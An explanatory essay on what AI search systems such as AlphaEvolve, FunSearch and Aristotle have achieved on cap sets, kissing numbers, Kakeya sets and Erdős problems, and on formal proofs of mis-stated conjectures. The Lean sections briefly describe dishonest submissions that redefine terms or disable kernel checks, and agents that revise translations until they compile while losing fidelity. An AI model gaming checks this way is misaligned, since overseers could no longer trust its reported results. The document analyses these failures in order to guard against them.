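According to Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, the system improved a kernel (a small program that runs on an accelerator chip) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The average kernel speed-up was 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

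These figures imply the kernel took roughly a twentieth of training time. If "23%" means the kernel's time fell by 23%, the kernel took 1/23 of training time, or 4.3%. If it means the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, its time fell by 18.7% and its share was 5.3%. As with AlphaDev, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain, but 1% of the training time for a very large model is a lot of computation.

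The scheduling heuristic works at the level of the whole system, deciding which machine in a data centre should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle, leaving processing capacity that no job can use. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator based on past workloads. After deployment, Google's measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulator's results and gave the average recovery of 0.7%.

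That figure is already a share of all the company's computing resources, so it doesn't need to be scaled down using Amdahl's law. It is much closer to the valued outcome than a kernel's running time is, but it is the company's own figure and outsiders cannot check it. Google's engineers also valued a rule they could read, debug and predict, which is partly why they preferred AlphaEvolve's short program to one based on a neural network.

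The white paper also reports a 32% speed-up for a graphics-processor kernel that computes attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. The benefit to a user depends on how much of the model's running time that kernel takes. If it takes a fifth, running it at 1.32 times the old speed cuts the model's total running time by about 5%.

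## Fixed-size constructions and questions about all sizes

A search usually scores objects of one size, such as point sets in eight dimensions or schemes for 4×4 matrices. But mathematicians often want to know how a quantity behaves as the size grows without limit (an *asymptotic question*). No finite test can settle such a question alone, but a theorem can sometimes extend one checked object to infinitely many sizes.

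### The product argument

A cap set is a set of points, each with n coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Coordinates are added modulo 3, so lines wrap around at the edges, and three different points lie on a line exactly when their sum is 0 in every coordinate. In one dimension, {0, 1} is a cap set but {0, 1, 2} is not, because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which equals 0 modulo 3.

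The product of two cap sets is also a cap set. If A is a cap set in m dimensions and B is a cap set in n dimensions, appending the coordinates of each point of B to those of each point of A gives |A|·|B| points in m + n dimensions. If three different points of this new set lay on a line, their A-parts would add up to zero modulo 3, so they would be either all different or all the same (if two of them equal x, the third must be −2x, which is x modulo 3). They cannot be all different, because A contains no lines, so they must be all the same. The same argument applies to the B-parts, so the three points would be identical, which contradicts the assumption that they were different.

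The product of k copies of a cap set with s points in n dimensions is a cap set with sᵏ points in kn dimensions. The largest cap sets therefore grow by a factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension in the long run. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) defines the capacity C as the least upper bound of s^(1/n) over all cap sets in all dimensions, so every verified cap set proves a lower bound on C. The largest cap set in six dimensions has 112 points, so C ≥ 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955.

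### FunSearch's 512 points

An eight-dimensional grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. FunSearch evolved a function that assigns a priority to each point, and a fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The score was the size of the resulting set. FunSearch reached 512 points. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the previous record as 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could also read the winning program and turn it into an explicit construction.

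The product argument turns 512 points into a growth factor of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. This is less than both the 2.1955 that follows from the six-dimensional cap set and the best lower bound at the time, 2.2180. An eight-dimensional cap set would need at least 586 points to beat 2.2180 in this way. For someone who only wants a better bound on C, a search that goes from 496 to 512 points has made no progress, even though the score rises by 16 and the check is exact.

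### How admissible sets raise the bound

Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved the asymptotic bound with a separate search for a different kind of object. This approach relies on a construction that Yves Edel published in 2004, which joins many products instead of using one.

Edel's construction starts with three cap sets in six dimensions, A₀ with 12 points and A₁ and A₂ with 112 each. They are compatible, meaning that no line has one point in each set, and no line has two points in A₀ and the third in A₁ or A₂. A list such as (1, 0, 2) stands for the product A₁ × A₀ × A₂, which is a cap set in 18 dimensions. The union of several such products is also a cap set if the lists form an *admissible set*. All the lists must have the same number of nonzero entries, no two may have them in exactly the same positions, and any three must have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1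 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. Compatibility at that position rules out a line with one point in each of the three products.

The lists (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) form an admissible set, because their middle entries are 2, 0 and 1. For any length m, the m lists with a single zero, ones before it and twos after it also form an admissible set. The m products then have m·12·112^(m−1) points in total, in 6m dimensions. With m = 25 this is 300·112²⁴, compared with 112²⁵ for the product of 25 copies of A₁, and the growth factor rises from 2.1955 to about 2.210.

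Applying the construction twice gives more. FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 lists of length 12, each with seven nonzero entries, which is the most that this length and number of nonzeros allow. Suppose the pattern above, with m = 7, supplies a new compatible triple in 42 dimensions, with 84·112⁶ points in the first set and 112⁷ in each of the others. FunSearch's lists then combine these into a cap set in 504 dimensions with

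792·(84·112⁶)⁵·(112⁷)⁷ points,

and the 504th root of this number is about 2.2184.

The program that produced the 792 lists treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this symmetry and used it to narrow later searches, which brought the bound to 2.2202. In August 2025, Zhai, Wei and colleagues reported a bound of 2.2203 in *X-evolve*, using lists of length 27 with 19 nonzero entries. Their system uses a language model to write programs with adjustable parts, then searches combinations of settings for those parts. The program that gave this result had about 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

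| Finite object or result | Growth factor per dimension |
|---|---|
| 512 points in 8 dimensions | at least 2.1810 |
| 112 points in 6 dimensions | at least 2.1955 |
| Edel, 2004 | at least 2.2173 |
| Tyrrell, 2022 | at least 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 792 lists of length 12 | at least 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, final result | at least 2.2202 |
| X-evolve, lists of length 27 | at least 2.2203 |
| Best possible with these six-dimensional sets | 2.2331 |
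| Proved upper bound on C | 2.756 |

The value 2.2331 comes from Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022). Lists of length m with w nonzero entries give at most (m choose w)·12^(m−w)·112^w points. By the binomial theorem, these maximums sum to 124ᵐ over all w, so none exceeds 124ᵐ, and 124^(1/6) is about 2.2331. Tyrrell did not expect computer searches for more admissible sets to raise the bound significantly. The later gains fit that forecast, covering about 15% of the distance from 2.2180 to 2.2331 and less than half a percent of the distance to 2.756.

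Small changes in a growth factor add up. Going from 2.2180 to 2.2202 guarantees about 10% more points in 100 dimensions and 2.7 times as many in 1,000. But in 100 dimensions, the factors 2.2203 and 2.756 lead to numbers that differ by a factor of more than two billion. The cap set problem is still open, because neither the capacity nor the exact size of the largest cap set in any dimension above six is known. Chen and Jiang are wrong when they write in their lecture notes that FunSearch solved it.

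Admissible sets, like cap sets, are finite, and a program can check them exactly. The search for admissible sets helped with the asymptotic question because its score measured the object that Edel's theorem uses.

### Other limits that one object can bound

Sometimes a fixed-size record immediately improves an asymptotic bound. The Shannon capacity of a noisy channel describes how many distinct messages it can carry per symbol, in the long run, with no risk of confusion. Suppose a channel has 15 symbols arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each symbol with either neighbour. A sender who chooses symbols one at a time can use seven that the receiver never confuses with each other, which gives 7⁵ = 16,807 safe strings of length five. Choosing whole strings can give more, because two strings are safe if the receiver cannot confuse their symbols in at least one position.

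Zhai and colleagues found 19,946 safe strings of length five. Joining safe strings end to end keeps them safe, so the product argument applies and the capacity is at least 19,946^(1/5), or about 7.244. This was higher than the existing bound, so the result improved both the finite record and the asymptotic one.

Difference bases give a bound without any products. A difference base for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences in {0, 1, 4, 6} cover 1 to 6. If Δ(n) is the size of the smallest such set, then Δ(n)²/n approaches a constant as n grows, and mathematicians have proved that the ratio is never below that constant. Any difference base therefore gives an upper bound on the constant. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives 16/6, or about 2.667, and the best set before AlphaEvolve, with 128 numbers for n = 6,166, gave 2.6571.

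AlphaEvolve lowered this to 2.6390, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, but only after the team gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets. Without that code, it did not beat 2.6571.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Matrix multiplication schemes extend to all sizes by recursion, which is their version of the product argument. Recursion on the 4×4 records gives exponents of about 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's scheme and 2.778 for AlphaTensor's scheme modulo 2. Theoretical bounds on ω, the best possible exponent, had been between 2.37 and 2.38 for decades before OpenAI's bound of 9/4, or 2.25.

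A 4×4 scheme would need 22 or fewer multiplications to match an exponent of 9/4, because 4^2.25 is about 22.6. A 3×3 scheme cannot match it, because it needs at least 19 multiplications, which rules out any exponent below 2.68. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1982 that no scheme of any size attains ω, because any scheme leads to another with a lower exponent.

The theoretical methods avoid this limit by working with a sequence of ever larger tensors and proving that good schemes exist for them. Fawzi and colleagues searched small sizes instead because work on the asymptotically optimal algorithm "does not yield practical algorithms". A scheme with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers would be a new record for its size but would not improve the known bound on ω.

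### Kissing numbers do not multiply

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions gives a lower bound on the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Two spheres fit if their touching points are at least 60° apart, as seen from the centre. The kissing number in two dimensions is 6. If the product argument worked, the kissing number in four dimensions would be at least 6 × 6 = 36, but it is 24.

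It fails because combined points end up too close together. A touching point x from one arrangement and a touching point y from another are placed in separate coordinates to form the point (x, y)/√2. If two combined points share x and their y-parts are separated by an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between the combined points is (1 + cos θ)/2. At θ = 60° this cosine is 0.75, so the combined points are only about 41° apart.

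Arrangements can be combined, though. Points that lie in separate sets of coordinates are 90° apart, so an arrangement in m dimensions and one in n dimensions fit together in m + n dimensions. But this gives far fewer spheres than the maximum. In 24 dimensions, two copies of an 11-dimensional arrangement of 604 spheres and one two-dimensional arrangement of 6 give 604 + 604 + 6 = 1,214 spheres, while the maximum is 196,560.

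Mathematicians have proved that kissing numbers grow exponentially, by a factor between about 1.15 and 1.32 per dimension in the long run. Those bounds come from general arguments, and no arrangement in 11 dimensions, including AlphaEvolve's record, can improve them.

That record has since been broken. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and build on each other's attempts. On 8 April 2026, one agent submitted an arrangement of 604 spheres that overlapped slightly. Other agents reduced the total overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, and the operators had to rewrite the verifier overnight because ordinary floating-point numbers were not precise enough. The agents then rounded the coordinates to whole numbers, turning 1.9999… into 2, and had a valid arrangement by 11 April. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing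 Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still gave 604 as the figure for 11 dimensions in late September.

Mikhail Ganzhinov, the mathematician who found the earlier record of 592, had said that the bound in 11 dimensions was "still quite weak" and that he expected it to go well beyond 600, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from a Finnish research institute. The best proved upper limit is 868, so the true value may be much higher than even 604.

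### Gains that spread to a few more sizes

Some constructions improve the bounds in several dimensions at once, but not in all dimensions. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) starts from a 48-dimensional lattice with 52,416,000 touching points. It selects a class of lines through the centre and uses each one to create extra points in higher dimensions. Adding one line to the class therefore raises the bound in all 13 dimensions.

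Yang and colleagues also prove general theorems about moving points into new dimensions. One applies when some of the touching points in an arrangement are at least 70.5° apart from each other, so that their cosines are at most 1/3. It shows that an arrangement exists in one more dimension with as many extra points as there are in that subset. For example, the six points around a circle include three that are 120° apart, so the theorem gives an arrangement of 6 + 3 = 9 points in three dimensions. This is correct, but the maximum is 12.

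A theorem of this kind holds in every dimension, but the gain from each use depends on finding a large subset with wide angles, which is again a search at a fixed size. Yang and colleagues report new bounds for 19 different dimensions. The gains range from one sphere in dimension 25 to 8,736 spheres in dimension 43. They consider finding a better arrangement only part of the work, and also ask why it exists and whether the mechanism behind it generalizes.

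### Why a record at one size can be enough

Fixed-size records can be valuable even when they have no asymptotic consequences. In 1694, Isaac Newton and David Gregory argued about whether 12 or 13 spheres could touch a central one in three dimensions, and mathematicians value the answer even though it leaves the growth rate open. This maximum, called the kissing number, is known exactly in only six dimensions: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. The last two values come from exceptional lattices that a formula for the growth rate would probably never reveal.

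Users of mathematics also work at particular sizes. A sender who needs strings of length five wants the best code for that length, and someone multiplying 4×4 blocks wants a good 4×4 scheme. If the designers wanted the record at that size, the score measures what they valued.

FunSearch's 512-point cap set illustrates both points. It was a real advance on a question mathematicians had asked about eight dimensions. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the previous record relied on a complex combination of lower-dimensional cap sets, while FunSearch built its set without being given a way to combine them.

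### Scoring a program on many sizes

Designers who want a construction for every size can at least test more than one size. In AlphaEvolve's *generalizer mode*, the evolving program takes n as input and must produce a construction for that n. Its score is an average over many values of n. The experiment on the mathematical olympiad's tiling problem had this form, but it tested only values of n that were perfect squares.

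An experiment on the Kakeya needle problem compared this mode with a search at fixed sizes. The task is to slide n thin triangles with different slopes along a line so that together they cover the smallest area. Mathematicians have proved that the smallest possible area shrinks at the rate 1/log n, up to a constant factor. Uri Keich gave a construction that achieves this rate when n is a power of two.

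When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve optimize the positions for a given n, it beat Keich's areas within five to ten rounds. The winning arrangements looked irregular, with no visible pattern to extend to larger n. The team then asked for short, readable programs and scored them on a mixture of small and large n. Those programs did worse than Keich's construction, especially as n grew.

AlphaEvolve made progress only after the prompt suggested starting from Keich's construction. It then adapted the construction to values of n that are not powers of two, but the area jumped just after each power of two, where the program placed an extra triangle far from the others. Further prompting reduced the jumps.

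An average over sizes is still a proxy for performance at all sizes. Suppose two programs build sets in a p×p grid, where p is a prime and smaller sets are better. One leaves out 10p points and the other leaves out p^1.5, rounded down. The first is better for every prime from 11 to 97, but the second is better for every larger prime. A search that tested programs only on primes below 100 would choose the wrong one, even if it counted every point correctly. Testing primes above 100 would reveal the mistake, but if the first program left out 1,000p points, the second would be better only for primes above a million.

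### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

The team's most successful use of generalizer mode was on a related problem in finite grids. The grid consists of all points with d coordinates, each from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic done modulo a prime p. A *Kakeya set* contains a full line in every direction. A *Nikodym set* is one where every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make each kind of set as small as possible.

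The open questions here fix the dimension d and let the prime p grow. A small Kakeya set for p = 13 does not provide one for p = 17, so the program has to work for infinitely many primes, and someone has to prove that it does. Taking products of a small Kakeya set in d dimensions gives small ones in 2d, 3d and so on, but only for the same p.

For three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

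p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points

for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. At p = 13 this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of at most a constant times p. Earlier work had also proved that the first term, p³/4, is the best possible, so no search could have improved it. At p = 1,009, a saving of p points would be about four millionths of the set.

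The results in four and five dimensions were similar. Their two largest terms matched those of the earlier construction, and the gains were in smaller terms, which the earlier paper had not tried to optimize. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was also identical to the earlier one outside a three-dimensional part of the grid, up to a change of variables. AlphaEvolve did not have that paper, so it had independently found most of a construction that involves nontrivial number theory.

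The score measured only how well these programs did on the primes in the test. When a program did well on many of them, Georgiev and colleagues gave it to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, and asked for a formula and a proof. In three dimensions they could compare the formula with the sizes they had computed, and in one case another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify. In four dimensions the proof used elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so there was no exact formula to compare. The team had to check that proof and the five-dimensional one by hand.

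With Nikodym sets, the most valuable result was a human improvement on a machine's idea. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not analyse well. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces and added probabilistic arguments. This gave a better construction than AlphaEvolve's, with a size of at most

pᵈ − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1 + o(1))·pᵈ⁻¹·log p

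for any fixed dimension d of three or more, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as p grows. In three dimensions the number in brackets approaches about 2.44. The result improved on the best known construction, and Tao wrote a separate paper with the details.

A two-dimensional experiment showed how much the outcome can depend on what people already know. The grid size q was the square of a prime, and mathematicians knew a Nikodym set that leaves out roughly q^1.5 points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out only a number of points proportional to q·log q. When the team mentioned in the prompt that the better size was possible, without changing the scoring, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a constant multiple of q^1.5 points, and it eventually matched the known result.

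In another run, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction. After a few hundred rounds it reproduced the construction and did slightly better, using small heuristics that the team says happened to work well for small primes. Such a heuristic reduces the size of the sets in the test, so its score is correct. But the goal was a gain for large primes, and there is no reason to expect one without a proof or much larger tests.

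### From small cases to a theorem

A search at small sizes can also help with a general question by producing examples that people can read. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a team that asked AlphaEvolve to find pairs of orderings of n cards for which the d-invariant, a measure of complexity, is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that when n is a power of two, the program shrinks to about five lines and the orderings between the chosen pair form a high-dimensional cube, which nobody had asked for and the score did not reward.

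With AlphaTensor, a pattern in small cases led to an almost complete answer for all sizes. Fawzi and colleagues applied it to multiplying a *skew-symmetric* matrix by a vector. In such a matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal (aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ), so the diagonal is zero. The usual method takes n(n − 1) multiplications for an n×n matrix. AlphaTensor found schemes for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the researchers saw a pattern in them, which they extended to every n and proved correct.

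The idea is to share one product between two rows. For each pair of rows i and j, calculate

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Swapping i and j changes the sign of both factors, so wⱼᵢ = wᵢⱼ and one multiplication serves both rows. The method then calculates qᵢ = xᵢ·(aᵢ₁ + … + aᵢₙ) for each row i. Adding qᵢ to the sum of the wᵢⱼ in row i gives entry i of the answer, because the terms containing xᵢ cancel.

This takes n(n − 1)/2 multiplications for the w terms and n for the q terms. One of them is unnecessary, because the w terms for all pairs and the q terms for all rows add up to zero, so the last w can be found by subtraction. The total is (n − 1)(n + 2)/2. That is five multiplications instead of six at n = 3, 54 instead of 90 at n = 10, and about half as many as the usual method for large n.

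The new scheme is close to the best possible among schemes of this type, in which each multiplication combines a sum of matrix entries with a sum of vector entries. A skew-symmetric matrix has n(n − 1)/2 entries that can vary freely. With fewer multiplications than that, some nonzero skew-symmetric matrix would make all the matrix sums zero, and the scheme would wrongly return zero for that matrix with every vector. So at least n(n − 1)/2 multiplications are necessary, and the new scheme uses only n − 1 more. At n = 1,000, it uses 500,499 multiplications, and the lower limit is 499,500.

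Fawzi and colleagues therefore describe the scheme as asymptotically optimal, a claim about all sizes that no test of individual sizes could have established. However, it is optimal only in the number of multiplications. Carried out as written, the scheme takes about 3n² operations, counting additions and subtractions, while the usual method takes about 2n².

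## Verified proofs of a statement other than the one intended

A proof can settle a question about all sizes. A computer can check the proof using a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Most recent AI work uses one called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type. For example, the type of 3 is "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, a small core program called the kernel works out the proof's type and accepts the proof only if this type matches the statement.

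A proof of "P(n) is true for every n" is a function that turns any number n into a proof of P(n). The kernel checks the function's code without running it on each n, much as a compiler can confirm that a function always returns a whole number.

For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 0 the sum is empty and equals 0². If the claim is true for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. Lean has an induction rule that combines these two proofs into a single proof that covers every n.

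Asymptotic statements can also be checked exactly. For example, "1/n approaches zero" means that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that 1/n < ε whenever n > N. The proof gives a suitable N for each ε, such as any whole number above 1/ε.

A dishonest submission to a system built on Lean might redefine a term in the statement so that it becomes trivially true, or switch off the kernel's checking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 open problems, blocks such tricks with a tool called Comparator. It requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. The kernel has had at least one exploitable bug, since fixed. Comparator also cannot check whether the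 trusted copy expresses the question that people meant.

### How a small slip makes a hard problem easy

Suppose someone wants to formalize the perfect cuboid problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the eighteenth century. The problem is to find a box whose edges, face diagonals and long diagonal all have whole-number lengths. A careless formal version might be that there are natural numbers a, b and c such that a² + b², a² + c², b² + c² and a² + b² + c² are all squares.

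In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. With a = 0, b = 3 and c = 4, the four sums are 9, 16, 25 and 25, which are all squares. The kernel would correctly accept this one-line proof, but a box cannot have an edge of length 0. The formal version lacks the hypothesis that a, b and c are positive.

A mistake can also make a statement true only because it applies to nothing. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of the same name, maintained by Google DeepMind, with 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. An early definition in the library was meant to describe polynomials with only odd coefficients, but it required the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd, including powers above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially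 true.

### Problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's AI system Aristotle on problem 124, and it produced a complete proof in Lean.

The problem concerns a set of different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, with each power of each number used at most once.

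In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each base. The answer then follows from Brown's criterion, a known result about lists of numbers in increasing order that start with 1. If each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. The number 27 meets this condition because the earlier numbers add up to 42.

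For the general case, let x be any number in the list. For each base d, let dᵐ be the smallest power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the earlier numbers.

The harder version leaves out 1, and more generally all powers below any chosen exponent. It also requires that the bases have no common factor. Without that condition it would be false. For example, if all the bases were even, every sum would be even too. The list starts at 3 or higher, so Brown's criterion no longer applies.

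In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Bloom explained that the harder version comes from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and the easier one from two problem collections he published alone in 1997. Terence Tao said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis" (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*).

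The error, if it was one, came before any formalization. Alexeev believed his formal statement was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's page, and Bloom agreed that the proof answers a question Erdős had asked in print. The version in DeepMind's library contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. He also noted, as weak evidence against this idea, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so the argument may have been overlooked.

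### Other Erdős problems

Problem 728 had a similar flaw. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than some fixed fraction of n and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. As stated, a = b = n is a solution for large n, because both products equal n!·n!. The corrected problem also requires a + b − n to be below a larger multiple of log n, which rules this solution out. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents a Lean proof of the corrected version. Kevin Barreto obtained the proof with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle in January 2026.

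One source for problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs, requires certain subgraphs to need *at most* countably many colours, while another omits "at most". A subgraph with no edges needs only one colour, so no graph can satisfy the second wording if such subgraphs count.

Later in 2026 Google DeepMind's proof-search agent AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems, and all nine proofs passed the same kind of check. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems and count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. For problem 138 the agent proved a variant, and for problem 12 it settled two of three parts, so both remain open. The first part of problem 741 uses "density", which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

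### Correct answers to the wrong question

The largest count of such mismatches comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), which did not use a proof checker. Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, and its built-in AI verifier passed 212 as potentially correct.

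Mathematicians then graded those answers and reached a clear verdict on 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 were valid proofs under a reading of the problem that missed his point, and the result was often trivial.

Nine of the 13 turned out to have earlier solutions in the literature. The other four seemed new, though two of them covered only part of a problem. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an earlier count of eight with prior solutions and five new, which Feng and colleagues have since revised.

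The team traced some mismatches to errors on Bloom's website or in Erdős's own papers. In problem 75, for example, the site had correctly copied a flawed statement from one of his papers. More often, Aletheia misread a term with several accepted meanings because nobody had given it the site's definitions. Formal statements written in advance would have prevented many of those misreadings but would not have helped with problem 75.

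Flawed statements are easier to solve and so are overrepresented among the solutions, which means a share of 50 in 63 does not show that most of the problems are badly stated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are flawed, and a system solves 80% of the flawed ones but only 1% of the others. It proves 40 flawed statements and about 10 sound ones, so about 80% of its proofs are of flawed statements, even though only 5% of all the statements are flawed. A proof of a long-open problem is therefore a reason to check the statement again.

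### How often formal statements are unfaithful

*Formal Conjectures* includes an audit of 100 statements, sampled at random from those not labelled as open research problems. At least 14 did not match their source, although people review every contribution to the library. Seven of the 14 were different problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so only those three could give a prover undeserved credit.

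The library's maintainers have also classified 291 errors they fixed. In 252 of them (87%), the informal text was clear and the formalizer got it wrong, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or forgetting that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Another 23 came from unstated conventions and 16 from faulty sources. Problem 124 is therefore less typical than its fame suggests.

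Error rates are higher when AI systems write the statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled (meaning that Lean could read it as a well-formed statement) and two language models each rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their best system, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, of which the models accepted 131. Three human reviewers examined the 67 rejected translations, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore unfaithful.

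Most of the agent's improvement in producing translations that compile came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the translations gained this way failed the faithfulness test. An agent that revises its code until it compiles is optimizing a score that doesn't measure whether the translation preserves the original meaning.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a related effect in a system for checking students' proofs. Experts judged the formal version unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, where students most needed an accurate check, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. The most likely cause was that a student's mistake kept the code from compiling and the system silently repaired the code.

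Newer models do much better on textbook material. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 were accepted on the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2, which was also the only judge. A second review classified only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. That review also used AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, although the team had first tested the review against human verdicts. These rates may not carry over to research problems, because textbook statements are usually clearer than a remark in an old problem collection.

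### Ways to catch a bad statement

Expert review can in principle catch all of these errors. In the forum thread on problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement before anyone celebrated. Bloom did this for the 18 statements in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI pipeline had formalized. But the audit found 14 errors in statements that had already passed review. A reviewer who only compares the code with the website will also approve an accurate copy of a flawed problem.

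Formalizers can also prove *sanity lemmas*, simple facts that should follow from a definition if it is right. Trying to prove that x + 1 satisfies the definition of odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake at once. More than a third of the statements in DeepMind's library are tests or basic facts of this kind. But these lemmas cover only what the formalizer thought of. In the cuboid example, someone who had not considered an edge of length 0 would be unlikely to write a lemma about it.

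Another method is to have an AI system try to prove both the statement and its negation. DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the library, and the results mostly reveal formalization errors. This works best when the error makes a statement easy to prove or disprove. It can miss a statement that is slightly weaker than intended but still too hard for the prover. A person also has to check the result, since a proof of an accidentally weakened conjecture looks like a success.

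For problems that ask for a number, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests whether Lean accepts proofs of different answers. If Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 6 and another that it is 7, the formal statement cannot express a question with one answer. The test flagged 225 statements across the paper's experiments, and two judges agreed that 187 of them were unfaithful. After being told about the two accepted answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on the 17 they had both called faithful. The test misses any error that leaves only one provable answer.

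Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof removes the temptation to adjust it to fit the proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, appeared in July 2026, the library already contained a formal version of the conjecture, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample disproved that version. This safeguard still depends on the earlier statement expressing the conjecture correctly.

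Lean programmers mark a missing proof with the word "sorry", so counting these marks is an easy way to measure how much of a project remains to be proved. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) rejects that count as a measure of quality. Its workflow treats a faithful statement without a proof as progress, and requires reverting any change that leaves an unfaithful statement with a proof.

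### The value of proving the wrong statement

Defenders of these proofs reply that they are useful because they expose badly stated problems. *Formal Conjectures* treats them as part of its auditing process. Bloom has regularly clarified problems on his site because of these discoveries. Attempts to formalize problem 978 showed that it needed several extra hypotheses, which the site now includes. Feng and colleagues planned to propose new wording for the problems that Aletheia had answered vacuously.

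Problem 124 is an example of this benefit. Erdős's easier version had been in print since 1997, but Tao said that nobody had noticed the connection to Brown's criterion until Aristotle found its proof within hours.

But the benefit depends on someone working out what the proof settles. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. A proof checker saves experts from looking for errors in an argument, but they still have to make both of those checks.

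## What optimization does to qualities left out of the score

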